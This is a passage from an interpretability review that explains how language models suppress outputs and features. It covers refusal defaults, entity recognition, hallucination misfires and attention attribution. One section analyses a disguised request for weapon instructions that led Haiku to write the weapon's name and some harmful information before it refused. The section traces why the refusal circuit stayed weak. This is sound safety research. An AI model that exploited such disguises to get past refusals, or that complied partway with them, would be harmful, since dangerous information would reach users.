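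With the same limit on changes, changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen for co-activation with the target. The colour result held on a second image generator and was in the same direction on a third, though only a vision-language model scored those two. Co-activation is a particularly bad way to find inhibitors, because a successful inhibitor is rarely active at the same time as its target.

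### Attention heads that suppress words

Researchers studied suppression before attribution graphs existed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined an attention head in GPT-2 Small. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, such a head would lower the score of a second "love". This makes the model less likely to repeat words by mistake.

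In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied suppression by telling Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to complete a sentence truthfully in one word but never to say a forbidden word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the two instructions conflict if the forbidden word is "California" but not if it is "Florida". On average, forbidding the correct answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding an incorrect one.

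The smallest version of the model has 1,057 components that write directly to the final position: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. Wang and colleagues took one component's output from the run where the correct answer was forbidden, put it into the matching run where an incorrect answer was forbidden, and measured how far the odds of the correct answer fell. Replacing the top 35 components was enough to reproduce the full effect. The two larger versions needed 36 and 34, although they have more components.

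Because this method compares two runs, the 35 components could have included some that stopped promoting "California" as well as some that actively inhibited it. Wang and colleagues found that the most important heads were inhibitory. They fed each head a word and checked whether it lowered that word more than others. The top ten heads did so, with an average score of −1.22, against 0.12 for the rest. Seven of the 35 components were MLP layers, which the researchers left for later work.

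The heads didn't follow a simple rule. The ten most important gave 19.64% of their attention to the forbidden word on average, compared with 0.86% for the rest, but the twelfth gave it only 0.04%. Some could also suppress the wrong word. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model completed the Golden Gate sentence with "California" 96.3% of the time. Changing "an obedient assistant" in the instructions to "an obedient assistant from California" lowered that to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the top answer. After what they call a moderate amount of effort, the researchers couldn't fully explain why even one of these heads attended where it did.

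The suppressor heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was also the correct answer, much as the GPT-2 head attends to words that earlier layers already predict. Haiku's late features for "Austin" and "rabbit" have a similar effect, but they belong to the MLPs, whose role *Forbidden Facts* left open. They also appear on prompts that don't tell the model to avoid anything. Attribution graphs are less helpful for studying the heads, which have no nodes. A head that suppressed "California" would appear only as part of a negative edge from the forbidden word to the output.

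All of this suppression acts on the score of a possible output, which can always be measured. If the instruction instead silenced a feature that recalls the bridge's location, comparing the two runs could still reveal the lost support for "California", but an ordinary graph of the model's wrong answer would have no node for that feature.

### Which inactive features matter?

Nearly all of the roughly 600 million inactive nodes on a twenty-token prompt are irrelevant to any question a researcher would ask. For example, a feature for Danish grammar is inactive when a user asks about basketball, though it would fire if the user switched to Danish. Some change to the input would probably activate almost any feature, so being able to fire isn't enough to make a feature's inactivity part of the explanation.

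Philosophers have the same difficulty with omissions. In *Causing and Nothingness* (2004), Helen Beebee discusses a woman who stops watering her neighbour's orchids, which then die. The orchids would have lived if she had watered them, but also if any other neighbour or a stranger on another continent had, so this counterfactual doesn't single out her omission as the cause. Beebee concludes that absences aren't causes at all, though they can appear in causal explanations. Inactive features fit this description fairly well.

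Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) describes a case that parallels disinhibition. Suzy is flying to bomb a target, and Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy, but nothing passes from his plane to Suzy's or to the target. Hall distinguishes this dependence from production, in which one event brings about another through a connected chain. An attribution graph records something close to production, so it would include a feature in Suzy's role but leave out features in Billy's and the enemy's. Ablating the feature in Billy's role would reveal the dependence.

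Jonathan Schaffer argues against treating dependence without production as second-rate in *Causes Need Not Be Physically Connected to Their Effects* (2004). Nobody would leave the trigger out of an explanation of a shooting, yet pulling the trigger works by removing something that prevented the shot, a catch that was holding back a spring.

Sarah McGrath's *Causation by Omission* (2005) counts an omission as a cause only if the missing event was normal and would have prevented the outcome. When orchids die for lack of water, this criterion picks out the neighbour who normally watered them rather than a stranger who never did. Applied to features, it favours default pathways, such as a "can't answer" feature that, unlike a feature for Danish grammar, normally fires when the model replies to a user. But what is normal depends on the class of prompts. The "can't answer" feature's inactivity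 is unusual among questions in general and ordinary among questions about famous athletes, so a researcher first has to choose a foil, the alternative prompt or output to compare with what happened.

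## A default pathway: how recognising a name switches off "I can't answer"

To explain why Haiku didn't apologise on the Michael Jordan prompt, Lindsey and colleagues compared it with a prompt about an invented person, Michael Batkin, on which Haiku did apologise. That apology needs explaining too, because a language model would ordinarily guess. When the researchers gave Haiku "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, outside the user-assistant conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". Text like this usually ends with a sport, and the model had no other information to base its answer on. Later training teaches the model to avoid such guesses when it acts as an assistant, so the researchers looked for a circuit that prevents them.

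### What promotes the apology

The analysis starts from "I", the first word of the apology about Batkin. In that graph, sports features push the model towards naming a sport, but a second pathway, centred on the group of "can't answer" features, outweighs them. On other texts, these "can't answer" features fire when the assistant questions the premise of a request or says it doesn't have enough information to reply.

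"Assistant" features directly excite the "can't answer" features. "Unknown name" features add to this excitation, and they receive input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that, by default, any conversation activates the "can't answer" features and any name activates the "unknown name" features, unless something inhibits them.

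The "can't answer" label is better supported than the "unknown name" label. The texts on which the "can't answer" features fire are enough to suggest their name. The "unknown name" features fire consistently on last names, and the researchers called them "unknown" because of their role in the circuit. The evidence for the default comes mainly from positive edges in the graphs of a few prompts. It is weaker than the evidence for the reward-model feature, which the researchers checked on 100 conversations.

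### Tracing the features that stayed quiet

If Haiku's default is to say it can't answer, something must suppress that response when it can. The researchers suspected that features for familiar people and topics do this. To test the idea, they computed a graph for the Jordan prompt that focused on the "can't answer" features they had found with the Batkin prompt. The graph showed what was keeping those features inactive or weak.

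Some of the inhibition came directly from features related to Michael Jordan. The rest came from "known answer" and "known entity" features, which fire when a user asks about people or things that the assistant is likely to know. The Jordan features also excite these, so recognising the name inhibits "can't answer" both directly and indirectly. It also inhibits the "unknown name" features.

This is the procedure of adding a feature by hand, with the Batkin prompt as the source of the guess.

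### Steering in both directions

If the proposed circuit is right, exciting the "known answer" features should make Haiku guess about Batkin, and inhibiting them should make it doubtful about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by steering each of the three groups of features. The strengths in the table are multiples of the features' usual activation, and the percentages are next-token probabilities.

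| Prompt | Group steered | Strength | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | "I", starting an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | Known answer | +5 | "Chess" (51%), "Tennis" (14%), "I" (9%) |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10 | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20 | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | None | – | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20 | A token leading to words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" (91%) |
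| Jordan | Can't answer | +20 | "I" (54%), "Basketball" (34%) |
| Jordan | Unknown name | +20 | "Basketball" (99%) |

The Batkin results all fit the prediction. Exciting "known answer" also lowered the other two groups to 13% and 32% of their original levels, as inhibition should. Once the model stopped apologising, it named a sport more or less at random, because the sports features were already promoting sports as answers and nothing in the prompt favoured a particular one.

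The Jordan results are more mixed. Inhibiting "known answer" raised the other two groups to 30% and 300% of their levels on the Batkin prompt, but it didn't bring back the apology. The outputs included "Playoffs", which doesn't express doubt, and "Underspecified", which may be the closest thing to a refusal because the prompt asks for a one-word answer.

The last row contradicts part of the proposed circuit. If "unknown name" features promote "can't answer", turning them up should have pushed Haiku towards an apology. Instead, the "can't answer" group stayed at 8% of its Batkin level, and Haiku still answered "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues couldn't get a refusal this way before the steering broke the model.

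The inhibition from the Jordan and "known answer" features may have been too strong. The "known answer" group was still fully active during this test, so a real excitatory input could have been too weak to overcome the inhibition. Alternatively, the "unknown name" features may only work in combination with something else that was present for Batkin and absent for Jordan. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that activating the "unknown name" features isn't sufficient for a refusal. It also makes their label less certain, since the label was based on their supposed role.

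Steering "unknown name" to −20 on the Batkin prompt reduced "can't answer" to 7%. Negative steering reverses the features' usual output rather than just removing it, which can inhibit "can't answer" even if the original excitation was small. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the connection than the size of the drop suggests, and it doesn't show whether the "Assistant" features could have kept "can't answer" active on their own. Setting the "unknown name" features to zero would be a better test of the default.

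Across the circuit, the researchers needed 5 to 20 times the usual activation to change the output. Yet on the original prompts, fairly modest differences in these features accompany the difference between an apology and an answer. The "known answer" group was still active for Batkin, at 28% of its Jordan level. This again suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism. Much of it probably lies in other features, or in computation hidden in error nodes and attention.

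Steering "known answer" up and down moved the other two groups in opposite directions, as expected from the negative edges. The direction of these effects still makes it reasonable to believe that recognising Jordan helps suppress the apology, but not that these three groups are the full explanation.

### A false answer about a familiar name

Lindsey and colleagues then used the circuit to study a mistake that Haiku made without any steering. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

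On the Batson prompt, "Assistant" features and two features for unknown names activated "can't answer", and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. Steering the "known answer" features to +5 made Haiku say that Batson was a researcher who had written several papers, but it declined to give a title. At +15, the other two groups of features were inactive, and Haiku called him an American author and credited him with a nonexistent book on business ethics, "The Batson Principle".

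On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though weakly compared with the Jordan prompt, and they inhibited "unknown name" and "can't answer". When the researchers steered these "known" features to −5, "unknown name" rose to 63% of its reference level and "can't answer" to 32%. At −10, they reached 80% and 57%. Haiku then refused to name a paper without more context, though it still said that Karpathy had written many influential ones.

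This is good evidence that the "known answer" activity helped Haiku answer instead of refusing. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features responded to a familiar name even though the model didn't know the answer. On this account, the label "known answer" is too strong, because the features track whether an answer seems likely to be available, and a famous name is only a rough guide to that.

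Haiku may, however, have had an answer to give. One of the paper's figures shows a reply that opens with the same false attribution, then credits the misattributed work mainly to Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, and then names a 2015 paper on image descriptions that Karpathy did write. The model therefore had some of the relevant knowledge, so either a refusal or better recall would have prevented the error.

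Lindsey and colleagues claim that at least some hallucinations come from a misfire of this kind. One example is enough to support that claim, but it doesn't establish how common such misfires are. The "Pickleball" completion probably has a different cause, since there was no conversation to activate the "Assistant" features. Without them, nothing would have activated "can't answer", so no inhibitor needed to misfire. The circuit explains only why the model attempted an answer. Which false answer it gave depends on other features, such as those that associate Karpathy with deep learning.

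### Known and unknown entities in Gemma and Llama

Earlier work on open models had found features for familiar and unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the model's internal vector at one place instead of predicting an MLP's output.

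Their dataset contained basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked each model about attributes of these entities, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. This division is rough because a model can guess an attribute correctly or fail to recall one it has learned.

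For each feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known and of unknown entities. If these fractions are $f^{known}$ and $f^{unknown}$, the feature's score as a detector of known entities is

$$s^{known} = f^{known} - f^{unknown}$$

and its score as a detector of unknown entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. The researchers gave each feature the lowest of its scores on the four types of entity and picked the feature with the highest result. That rules out a feature that recognises only basketball players. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

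The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers and worked across all four entity types. In the smaller Gemma, a known-entity feature fired on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-entity feature fired on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". A further check used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

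They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities of each type, some of which it refused without steering. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for every type, and preventing the model from writing that direction to the residual stream greatly reduced them. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly. They compared these results with steering by ten random features. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

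Individual replies changed as the feature labels suggest. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer where LeBron James was born. When asked about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, the model normally replied that it had no access to such information. Turning up the known-entity feature made it invent a career in professional baseball and a birthday in August 1994 for him.

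The autoencoders were trained on the base models, before any chat training, yet their features affected refusals in the chat models. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training reused an existing way of recognising names. This fits well with the Haiku account, in which training connects recognition to a new tendency to decline.

Their results show that the two directions can change the rate of refusal, but not that the model refuses by default when nothing inhibits refusal. The relative strengths of the directions also differ from those in Haiku. Turning up unfamiliarity worked very well in Gemma but failed on Haiku's Jordan prompt. This is only a rough comparison, because the Gemma refusal rates are for names the model didn't know, so there was no strong recognition to counteract.

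### Recognition also changes attention

Ferrando and colleagues found a second effect of these features that an attribution graph would miss. To answer a question about a film, Gemma first gathers the parts of the title at its last token. Attention heads in later layers then copy facts from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer.

These heads paid more attention to known entities than to unknown ones. Steering with the known-entity feature increased their attention to the name, while steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced it, even for an entity the model knew. The unknown-entity features had a subtler effect in the 9-billion-parameter model.

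An unfamiliar name can therefore both promote a refusal and make the model less likely to retrieve facts that would support an answer. Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so they could show the first effect but not the second. If Haiku works similarly, which nobody has shown, the missing effect on retrieval may be one reason the features in its graph had such limited power.

In the same study, Ferrando and colleagues took answers from the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, removed all refusals, and looked for features that separated correct answers from mistakes. One feature, which also fires on text about undisclosed or unknown information, scored 73.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. So the model had some internal sign that it might be wrong on many questions it went on to answer wrongly, which complicates the idea that models hallucinate because they lack any internal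 signal of what they don't know.

### Is refusal the default in other models?

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) argues that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has the opposite default, which is to answer. Kazei asked it 784 factual questions, including obscure ones about events before its training data ended and others about events afterwards. It refused 147, all about later events. Of the 296 questions about earlier events, it answered 156 wrongly instead of refusing.

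If an unrecognised fact left a default refusal in place, some of those 156 errors should have been refusals. Qwen appears instead to try to answer unless a cue, such as a recent year, indicates that the question is beyond its training data. Kazei also searched 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features and found several that marked refusals, but none that marked wrong answers in general. This fits the idea that answering is the default and refusing needs an active signal. The failure to find a feature for wrong answers is weaker evidence than the pattern of refusals, because the autoencoder captured only about half the variation in the model's states.

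One refusal feature promoted the word "As", which begins Qwen's usual "As of my knowledge cutoff". Steering this feature changed the first word to a typical refusal opening on all 30 test questions that the model had got wrong. But only about a third of the full replies were refusals, and forcing the opening words without changing the model's internal state worked just as well. This is a reason for caution about the Haiku table, which gives probabilities only for the next token. The experiments on Karpathy and Batson are stronger in this respect because they include whole sentences.

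Kazei's controls also show that strong steering can change behaviour partly through its size. In Gemma 2 2B, a push about a third as long as the model's own internal vector turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for random directions. With a push nearly as long as the vector, the figure rose to 40%, but random directions reached up to 20%. Ferrando and colleagues pushed about twice as hard as this stronger push, which makes their comparison with random features particularly important.

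Gemma 2's behaviour doesn't clearly support Kazei's grouping of it with Haiku as a model that abstains by default. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests how well models know a wide range of entities, found that Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B each gave responses matching the entity's description 38.8% of the time. Gemma hallucinated on 58.67% of questions and Llama on 30%, so they abstained on about 2.5% and 31% respectively. A model that abstains as rarely as Gemma either has a weak default or overrides it almost every time. The default can also depend on the type of question. The older Gemma 2B refused nearly every question about basketball players but answered enough about films, cities and songs for Ferrando and colleagues to study its mistakes.

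Training may account for much of this variation. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no equivalent training. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. This could come from a strong default towards refusal or from a strong response to recent dates, and we can't tell which from refusal rates alone.

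Refusals can also have triggers unrelated to unfamiliar names. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that adding an extra answer option can make a model abstain from a question it can answer. According to the paper, the middle layers still represent the correct answer, but later layers override it. If so, this differs from Haiku's circuit, where a known answer removes the refusal.

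*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, reports a small follow-up using the Jordan and Batkin names. Adding Jordan features to the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most likely word. The model was already guessing a sport before the change, so the result shows that Jordan features carry the association with basketball, but not that they suppress a refusal.

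Later studies best support the claim that features for familiar and unfamiliar names affect whether a model answers. The default seems to vary between models. None of these studies traced a negative connection from known-entity features to refusal features, so the evidence for that connection still comes from Haiku.

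## When a feature fails to fire: a late refusal and the role of attention

A feature can be inactive because something suppresses it, as in Haiku's "can't answer" circuit, or because nothing activates it. Lindsey and colleagues found a likely example of the second case when they gave Haiku a disguised request for instructions for making a weapon. Haiku immediately refused the plain version. The disguised version made it assemble the weapon's name from parts, and Haiku wrote the name and gave some harmful information before beginning to refuse at the start of the next sentence.

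### What the graphs explained

In the graph of the immediate refusal, the word "make" and features for the weapon together activated features for making that weapon. These features, along with features for requests and dialogue, activated "harmful request" and refusal features, which promoted "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

The graph for the first word of the reply to the disguised request was very different. Several operations each found one part of the weapon's name and promoted it directly in the output, but the model never combined the parts into a feature for the weapon itself. Haiku also had roughly a 10% chance of garbling the end of the name, which fits this account. Without that feature, a refusal circuit had nothing to respond to at this point.

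Once Haiku had written the name, it was part of the input to later steps. The graphs traced the next few words to copying, grammar and the repetition of earlier patterns, with no strong path towards a refusal. The refusal came later, when "harmful request" features combined with "new sentence" features, which respond to full stops, to promote the word "However".

The graphs therefore gave a reasonable account of the words Haiku wrote, but they didn't explain why the refusal circuit failed to activate as soon as the name was in the text. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a general shortcoming of their method.

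### Looking for the missing refusal

The researchers then looked directly at feature activations, using the plain request as a reference. On the weapon's name, they found two plausible features related to harmful requests or refusals. One was at about 30% of its maximum on the plain request, and the other at about 10%. So the circuit was active, but much more weakly than usual. A few related features fired earlier in the prompt, but these were either weaker still or less specific.

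Features for the weapon and features for a user asking how to do something were both active. Lindsey and colleagues compared the graphs, which suggested that Haiku hadn't combined the two into a representation of the user asking how to make the weapon. The features for making the weapon did fire later, when Haiku restated the request in its own words.

To test this idea, the researchers activated one of these combined features on the weapon's name, at 10 times the value it reached later in the reply. This activated "harmful request" features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. They also tried features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts. These raised the probability of an immediate refusal from almost nothing to at most 6%, and some other continuation was more likely at every strength they tried, though Haiku sometimes refused before the next sentence.

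The second test is a useful control because it suggests that strengthening the topic alone isn't enough to activate the feature. But a tenfold increase is so strong that it would have activated a suppressed feature too. The reason for calling this feature undriven is that it fired as soon as the topic and the request appeared together in the text. Breaking down its inputs at the earlier token would test this more directly.

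The missing feature doesn't explain the whole delay either. After Haiku restated the request, two features for making the weapon were active at roughly 80% of their levels on the plain request, yet the probability of a refusal was only about 5%. Lindsey and colleagues think the pressure to finish a grammatical, consistent sentence kept Haiku writing.

Haiku can also refuse without the combined feature. In the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe another disguised version of the request, which Haiku refused from the first word. In the graph, features for the weapon connected directly to "harmful request" features, and they found no features specific to making the weapon. When they changed the request to a harmless one about detecting the weapon, Haiku still refused, and its reply wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one.

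One of the weapon features seemed to drive this refusal, but it fired more strongly on a plainly worded question about detection, which Haiku answered. Tracing the "harmful request" features further back led mostly to error nodes. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the disguise resembled attacks that Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence. The lack of a combined feature therefore plausibly explains the first late refusal, but it isn't a general rule for when Haiku refuses.

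### Why the test needed unfrozen attention

Intervening on the combined feature produced a refusal only when Ameisen and colleagues let the attention patterns change. In most of their experiments, they keep these patterns fixed at their values from the original run, to match the assumptions of the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues don't identify the heads that made the difference. The refusal probably depended on information elsewhere in the prompt as well as on the feature they had switched on. Changing the vector at one position changes the queries that heads in later layers compute there. If attention can change in response, those heads can bring in information that supports a refusal, but if it is frozen, they keep reading from the same positions as when Haiku was complying.

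Another of their experiments gave opposite results depending on whether attention was frozen. The researchers set the "new sentence" features to zero at the point where Haiku would have written "However". With attention frozen, Haiku mostly refused directly instead of writing "However", because some refusal features were already promoting "I". With attention free to change, it kept complying. The "new sentence" features therefore seem to affect whether Haiku refuses at all, but when attention is frozen they only affect how the refusal begins.

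Freezing attention can hide the cause of a missing feature in the same way. If a single head connects a source feature to a target at a later position, the contribution to the target's pre-activation is

$$a_s\,\alpha_h\,c_{h,\,s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $\alpha_h$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the source's position, and $c_{h,\,s \to t}$ is the fixed strength of the connection through that head. An inactive source makes this product zero. So does an active source that the head ignores.

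In an invented example, a feature for making a weapon has a threshold of 1.5. It receives +1 from weapon features at its own position, and an attention head can add up to +2 from a request feature elsewhere. On a plain request, the head gives the request 60% of its attention, so the pre-activation is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 and the feature fires. On a disguised request, the head gives it only 5%, so the pre-activation is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and the feature does not fire.

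A researcher who traced the silent feature by hand would find contributions of +1 and +0.1 and no inhibitor, and could correctly call it undriven. But the trace would treat the 5% as fixed, so it couldn't show why the head attended so little to the request. Ferrando and colleagues found that unfamiliarity features reduce attention to names in Gemma, which shows that features can reduce attention in this way.

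### Attributing attention to pairs of features

The method that Kamath and colleagues published in July 2025 explains the attention scores themselves. Each attention head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position it can attend to. The head's score for a position is the dot product of the query and that position's key. The softmax function then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one.

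If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at the query and key positions, the score is

$$S = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the query and the key. Kamath and colleagues write each vector as a sum of active features, a constant bias $b$ and an error $e$ that the features fail to capture:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a_j v_j + b + e_k$$

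Here $v_i$ is the vector that represents feature $i$. Multiplying everything out gives

$$S = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms involving } b \text{ or } e$$

Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. The terms add up exactly to the head's score for that position, so positive terms raise the score and negative terms lower it. The researchers list the terms by size so that a person can read the largest. The list can be long, since 200 active features on each side would give 40,000 terms for just one head and one pair of positions.

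These features come from sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of a CLT. Two CLT features may be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes between them through attention heads grows exponentially with that distance. With features at every layer, each edge passes through only one layer of attention, so the researchers can calculate how much each head contributed to it. However, the effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear, which makes those parts of the graph harder to trust.

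One of their examples asks Haiku to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt says red instead. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two sets of attention heads checked whether the colour and the fruit matched.

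The researchers call these concordance heads and discordance heads. In the concordance heads, yellow features on the query side interacted positively with banana features on the key side, so these heads attended to "banana" when the colour was right. In the discordance heads, the same interaction was negative. Red features had the opposite effect on both. The discordance heads paid less attention to "banana" on the yellow prompt because two active features interacted to lower its score.

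Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by turning down one yellow feature and turning up one red feature in only the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Haiku's answer changed to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may have to signal a match before Haiku answers "Yes", while one clear mismatch is enough to produce a "No".

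Their other experiments show that it can be difficult to locate a cause in one head. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to change this prediction, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the others. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head compensates. Freezing attention can therefore also make a single head look more important than it is.

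### When a refusal feature blocks attention

The method also filled the gap in the graph for the World War II question. The heads that selected the answer responded to "correct answer" features on the key side, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Anthropic's researchers could then examine these heads when Haiku later failed to pick the right option on similar questions.

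In the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel and colleagues describe 129 two-option questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do something harmful with the answer, Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

The "correct answer" features were still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, so Haiku usually still represented which option was right. But the heads that normally select the correct option no longer reliably attended to it. Goel and colleagues traced this to a "refuse and redirect" feature, which usually fires when the assistant detects harm and offers an alternative. This query-side feature interacted negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side. In one of the heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of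 features.

Negatively steering the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93%. Doing this only on the query side of some middle-layer heads gave the same result. This is good evidence that the feature lowered accuracy by changing where those heads attended, and it rules out the simpler explanation that the model selected the right answer and a later layer reversed it.

The results on the key side are less clear. Turning down the "harm detection" feature on the correct option didn't consistently restore the right answer, though turning it up on the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may be spread over more features and layers, and some of the interaction involves error terms that haven't been fully characterised. The work is presented as preliminary.

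In the late refusal, information Haiku needed may not have reached the refusal features. In these questions, an active refusal feature stopped other information from being selected. The second case is easier to explain because its cause is active on the prompt and has a negative term that researchers can find. They also knew beforehand which heads and positions to inspect.

### What attention attributions leave out

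A position can lose attention without any change in its own score. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, a request with a score of 3 and another word with a score of 1. The request gets 88% of the attention. If the other word's score rises to 6, the request's share falls to 5%, although no term in the request's score has changed. To explain why the request got so little attention, a researcher has to look at what raised the other word's score.

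Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can calculate the terms for every position, including negative terms, but a person still has to search them for the important inhibitory effects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which studies features through the model's fixed weights, partly addresses this by also ranking features after they have competed for attention in the softmax.

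Inactive features cause a more basic problem. Every term in the sum contains the activations of both features, so the term is zero if either is inactive. In the late refusal, a head may not have attended to the request because a query-side feature that would normally direct attention to it was inactive. The attributions for that prompt would then contain no negative term. They could show that the score was low, but not which inactive feature would have raised it.

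Later methods mostly help explain attention that did occur. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the signals that cause a head to attend to a position, using a single run of the original model and no replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include a new type of node for attention developed by a team at Fudan University.

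Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model to use fewer attention connections. To account for 90% of the attribution behind an edge, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than ordinary GPT-2, and 3.4 times fewer heads. Unused pairs have an attribution of exactly zero, so the method can skip them. This makes the explanations much shorter, but the method would also skip a connection that should have been used and wasn't.

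Attributions for individual examples can also miss the rule that a head follows. Haiku reads years such as 1776 as two tokens, "1" and "776", and *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head that attends from the second token to the first. The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the other digits, which suggested that the head would work for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the attributions had not shown.

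They had more success with a head that tends not to connect places that belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. Its weights help explain why, since a country's query tended to point away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and was almost unrelated to those of cities elsewhere (+0.01). This explains fairly directly why the head ignored certain positions, and it doesn't depend on a single prompt.

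On ordinary text, the pattern was harder to recognise. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of "a", so the two positions represented different countries. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with other African countries gave a median of 0.27, so much of the fall came from removing "Ivory Coast", and only the remaining drop, from 0.27 to 0.08, can be attributed to the match with Zambia.

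## Comparing prompts to ask why the model did not do something

In both Haiku cases, the researchers used a second prompt (the one about Batkin, or the plain request for weapon instructions) to work out which inactive features to look at. Ameisen and colleagues expect comparisons like these to be key to many future circuit analyses. Even so, the joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues lists as an open question how to find the suppressive edges that explain why a model didn't behave differently.

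A comparison helps because "Why didn't the model apologise?" is an incomplete question. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that to explain why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), we have to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of Q's not happening. Suppose someone asks why Haiku answered the question about Jordan rather than the one about Batkin. Recognising Jordan's name helped cause the answer, and nothing corresponding happened for Batkin. The "Assistant" features were active both times, so they can't explain the difference.

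*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates the point with the sentence "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". This is a good explanation of why Elmo drank water rather than nothing, but a bad one of why he drank water rather than tea. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) also argues for stating the foil because people tend to assume one anyway, and it may not be the one the explanation addresses.

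*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) explains why a language model predicts one next word, the target, rather than another, the foil. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary methods usually attribute this mostly to the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". The important word is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking". One of the paper's methods erases each input word in turn and measures how much more this lowers the target's score than the foil's.

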